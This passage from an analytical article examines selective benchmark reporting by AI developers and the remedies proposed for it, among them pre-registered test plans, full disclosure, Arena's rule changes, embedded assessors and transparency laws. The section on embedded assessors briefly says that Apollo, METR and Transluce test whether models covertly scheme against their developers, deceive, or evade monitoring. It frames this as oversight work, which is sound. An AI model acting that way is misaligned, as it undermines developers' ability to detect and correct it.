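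A model can top the index and still fall short at work even if its developer gamed no tests and withheld no results. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. In their October test, models did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones such as coding and data analysis.

The work tasks are still a useful check because the models' developers didn't choose them or decide whether to publish the scores. If one company's models regularly did worse on several such private tests than their index scores predicted, that would be much better evidence of selective reporting or of training aimed at public benchmarks. Outsiders would still need other evidence, such as the company's internal results, to tell those two apart.

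## What would make published results more complete?

Independent testers can fill in some missing results, but only the developer can see all of them. Most of the changes that could make published results more complete limit a developer's choices about which benchmark to report, which settings to use, or which model version or run to count. Publishing standard errors and item-level results doesn't limit these choices, but it helps readers judge the published scores.

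| Remedy | Limits the choice of benchmark? | Settings? | Version or run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the tests in advance | Yes | If the plan fixes them | If the plan fixes them |
| Publishing every result | Yes, among the tests it ran | Yes | Yes |
| Standard errors and item-level results | No | No | No, but they show how much luck could matter |
| Stated criteria for retiring tests | Only for tests already in use | No | No |
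| Testing by outsiders | If the outsider picks the tests | Yes | Only among versions the outsider can use |

### Naming the tests in advance

A developer could publish a testing plan before it tests a new model. The plan would list the benchmarks, fix the settings and state which score counts, such as the average of five runs. Readers could then compare the plan with the launch table and see whether any listed test was missing.

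Developers have to register their plan early, because they test unfinished versions throughout training and learn where a model is strong. In the earlier example of two models that are equally good on average but have different strengths, a developer that picked the best 8 of 20 tests after seeing the final scores would show a lead of about 4.6 points. If it picked the 8 tests from an unfinished version's scores, registered them and then tested the final model, it would still show a lead of about 3.0 points, assuming the model's strengths hadn't changed. The lead is smaller because the developer can no longer pick tests on which the final model got lucky, but it can still pick subjects that favour its model.

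A developer can register a testing plan without revealing an unreleased model. It publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan's text, and releases the plan at launch. Anyone can then recalculate the code, which won't match if the developer has changed even one word. A registry would have to accept only one plan per model, or a developer could register several and reveal the most convenient one.

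Medicine has tried advance registration on a large scale. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary care also improved over those decades and made further gains harder.

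Someone also needs to check published results against the registered plans. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals, as part of the COMPare project, and found misreported outcomes in 58.

AI developers have little experience with such plans. STREAM asks whether a developer registered in advance which results would change its conclusion about a dangerous ability. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues graded stated concretely what those results would be, let alone registered them in advance.

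The main objection to a fixed list of benchmarks is that it ages quickly. Of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, only two appeared in OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A developer that had promised in 2025 to report the same 15 tests for two years would now be reporting scores that no longer separate the leading models. Its list would also leave out FrontierCode 2.0, which came out two weeks before Claude Fable 5.2. Another objection is that developers can train for the tests on a known list.

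A list of tests that changes on a schedule would go out of date more slowly than a fixed one. If a developer reported 12 tests and replaced the four oldest at each launch, every test would last for three launches, and any two successive launches would share eight tests. The developer could still add other tests, labelled as chosen later. It could also commit to a rule instead of a list, such as reporting every test that is in an independent index on launch day. The index's maintainers would decide when to replace a test, and the developer couldn't drop one because of a bad score.

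### Publishing every result

Full disclosure would cover all three choices. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Claude Mythos 5.1, so at least one developer already has its results in a form it can share, and a downloadable file could hold them all. The main burden would be explaining the results, since scores from broken runs or unfinished versions could easily mislead readers.

A more serious objection is that disclosure rules could discourage testing by giving developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR acknowledges this problem in a preliminary note on what companies should share about risks. METR also acknowledges that disclosure could leak competitive information, and it proposes sharing some material only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

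The objection is strongest for tests that a developer runs only out of caution, and weaker for coding or maths tests, which developers need anyway to improve their models. Still, a rule that covers only completed tests can't reveal what a skipped test would have shown. An advance list of tests would help because it commits the developer to run them as well as to publish the results.

Developers could disclose much of what matters without publishing every score. If a developer stated that it had tested ten versions and picked the best, readers could estimate how much luck might have raised the score, even if they knew nothing else about the other nine.

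Developers could also have disclosed more in some cases without compromising security. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a procedure. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could learn a lot from one example, redacted if necessary, while most of the test stayed private.

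### The Arena's new rules

In the dispute over private versions on Chatbot Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that the Arena permanently publish the score of every version a developer submits and limit how many versions each developer can test.

In its response, Arena (formerly LMArena) instead announced three milder changes. It would state that every developer may test several versions before release, and it would mark models that no longer take part in votes. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until it received 2,000 more votes. Arena continued to publish results only for publicly available models, so the rejected versions' scores would stay private.

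The first change makes it clearer to smaller developers what they may do, but it doesn't limit selection. The "provisional" label does warn readers, but only if a developer tests more than ten versions, which is a fairly high threshold. If a developer tested ten equally good versions and each had 2,000 votes, the best score would be about 12 points too high on average, and about 6 points too high after 2,000 more votes.

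Arena could remove this bias without revealing any private scores by counting only votes cast after the developer had chosen a version. With 2,000 such votes, a score would have a standard error of about 8 points. This would delay the new model's entry into the ranking when public interest is greatest. Arena objects to stricter rules because private testing helps developers find their best models, but they could still do that if the votes they used for choosing didn't count towards the public score.

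### Error bars and item-level results

Publishing standard errors takes almost no effort, and Anthropic did so for Terminal-Bench-Science in its table for Claude Fable 5.1. But error bars don't account for how the results were selected, so they can make a table of hand-picked results look more convincing than it should.

Item-level results are more useful. They let outsiders make paired comparisons between models, which are less noisy than comparisons of total scores. If someone later finds a faulty item, anyone can recalculate every model's score without it. Xu and colleagues could estimate the effect of luck on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard only because they had a table of every entry's result on every task.

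Developers may worry that publishing files of item-by-item results would leak the test's content into training data. For tests marked right or wrong, a file needs only an item number and a 1 or 0 for each run, with no questions or answers. Publishing full transcripts would allow more checks, such as looking for copied solutions, but would also expose the items. A benchmark's maker could keep the transcripts private and let a few researchers inspect them.

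### Rules for retiring a benchmark

A developer that announces in advance a rule for when it will stop reporting a test can't later use saturation as an excuse for dropping it. The rule should depend on scores published before the new model is tested. For example, a developer could retire a test once the best models from three companies all score within two points of the estimated ceiling and paired comparisons don't show a clear difference between them. The developer should still publish its new model's score when it retires the test, so that the decision doesn't hide a result.

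A developer should retire a test only when scores are high and the differences between models are not statistically significant. If the rule considered only significance, developers could retire small tests whenever they liked, because a 30-item test often fails to separate models at any level of performance. High scores alone are not enough either, since some high-scoring tests still show real differences.

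Any such rule depends on an estimate of the ceiling, and faulty items make that estimate uncertain, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI documented its withdrawal from that test well, but it gave its reasons only when it announced the decision.

When leading developers retire a test, developers further behind, such as Sarvam AI, lose a way to compare their models with the leading ones. Leading developers could reduce this problem by continuing to run retired tests that are cheap and listing the scores in an appendix.

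### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers can choose their own benchmarks and settings, but they usually see only the models a developer releases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is not enough, partly because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Seeing only released models also makes selective reporting hard to detect, since the rejected versions and unpublished scores are inside the company.

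In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The six team members received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes the results of its assessments. Anthropic can't veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shares it with evaluators who can publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

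Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's first report under the arrangement, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether any findings depended on the missing material. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know what kind of evidence is missing, which an ordinary launch table doesn't show.

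OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

| Assessor | What it will assess | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
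| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of its monitoring is planned | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

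OpenAI can ask for time before publication, and its September principles include time to fix problems first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). It may also ask for confidential information to be redacted. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), allow redaction of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

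Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. This right is a useful safeguard because a developer that redacts too much will at least attract attention. But a reader still can't tell whether a particular redaction protected a trade secret or the company's reputation.

Transluce's work is the most relevant to selective reporting because it will examine internal tests that OpenAI doesn't publish. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which access it requested and what OpenAI declined. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public wouldn't see a bad result for a version that OpenAI never releases. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

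OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

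Closer access can make an evaluator less independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself has disclosed such ties and says it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Financial auditors face much stricter rules on conflicts of interest.

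METR's record is some evidence against the suspicion that it would go easy on Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR had read five passages missing from the public version and the answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, so nobody has seen what happens when a company wants to end an inconvenient assessor's access. A fixed-term contract or a legal right of access would protect that access better than goodwill.

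The published terms of these arrangements cover safety but not the scores in a launch table. An assessor inside the company could check those scores with fairly little effort, by using the company's records to count how often disappointing results go unpublished compared with others. Publishing those counts would not reveal trade secrets.

### Transparency scores and legal duties

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, grades AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These include whether a developer reports evaluations of its model's capabilities and whether outsiders could repeat them. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The drop is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies.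 The score is also a poor measure of selective reporting. It covers other subjects, such as training data, and a developer could earn credit for its evaluations by publishing a few flattering tests in enough detail.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more information, but mostly for regulators. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers systemic risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report that gives the results of the relevant evaluations, explains how they got the model to do its best, and includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random choice prevents the developer from showing only reassuring examples. The public gets at most a summary,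 and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes a firmer duty to publish. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

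Neither the EU code nor the California law would require a developer to publish a disappointing score on an ordinary maths or coding benchmark. If a danger test produces a worrying result, the developer should report it to the AI Office under the EU code, and should reflect it in the public summary under the California law if the test was part of its risk assessment. But the California law requires only a summary of results, not a table of scores, and it lets developers write the framework that determines how they assess the risk.
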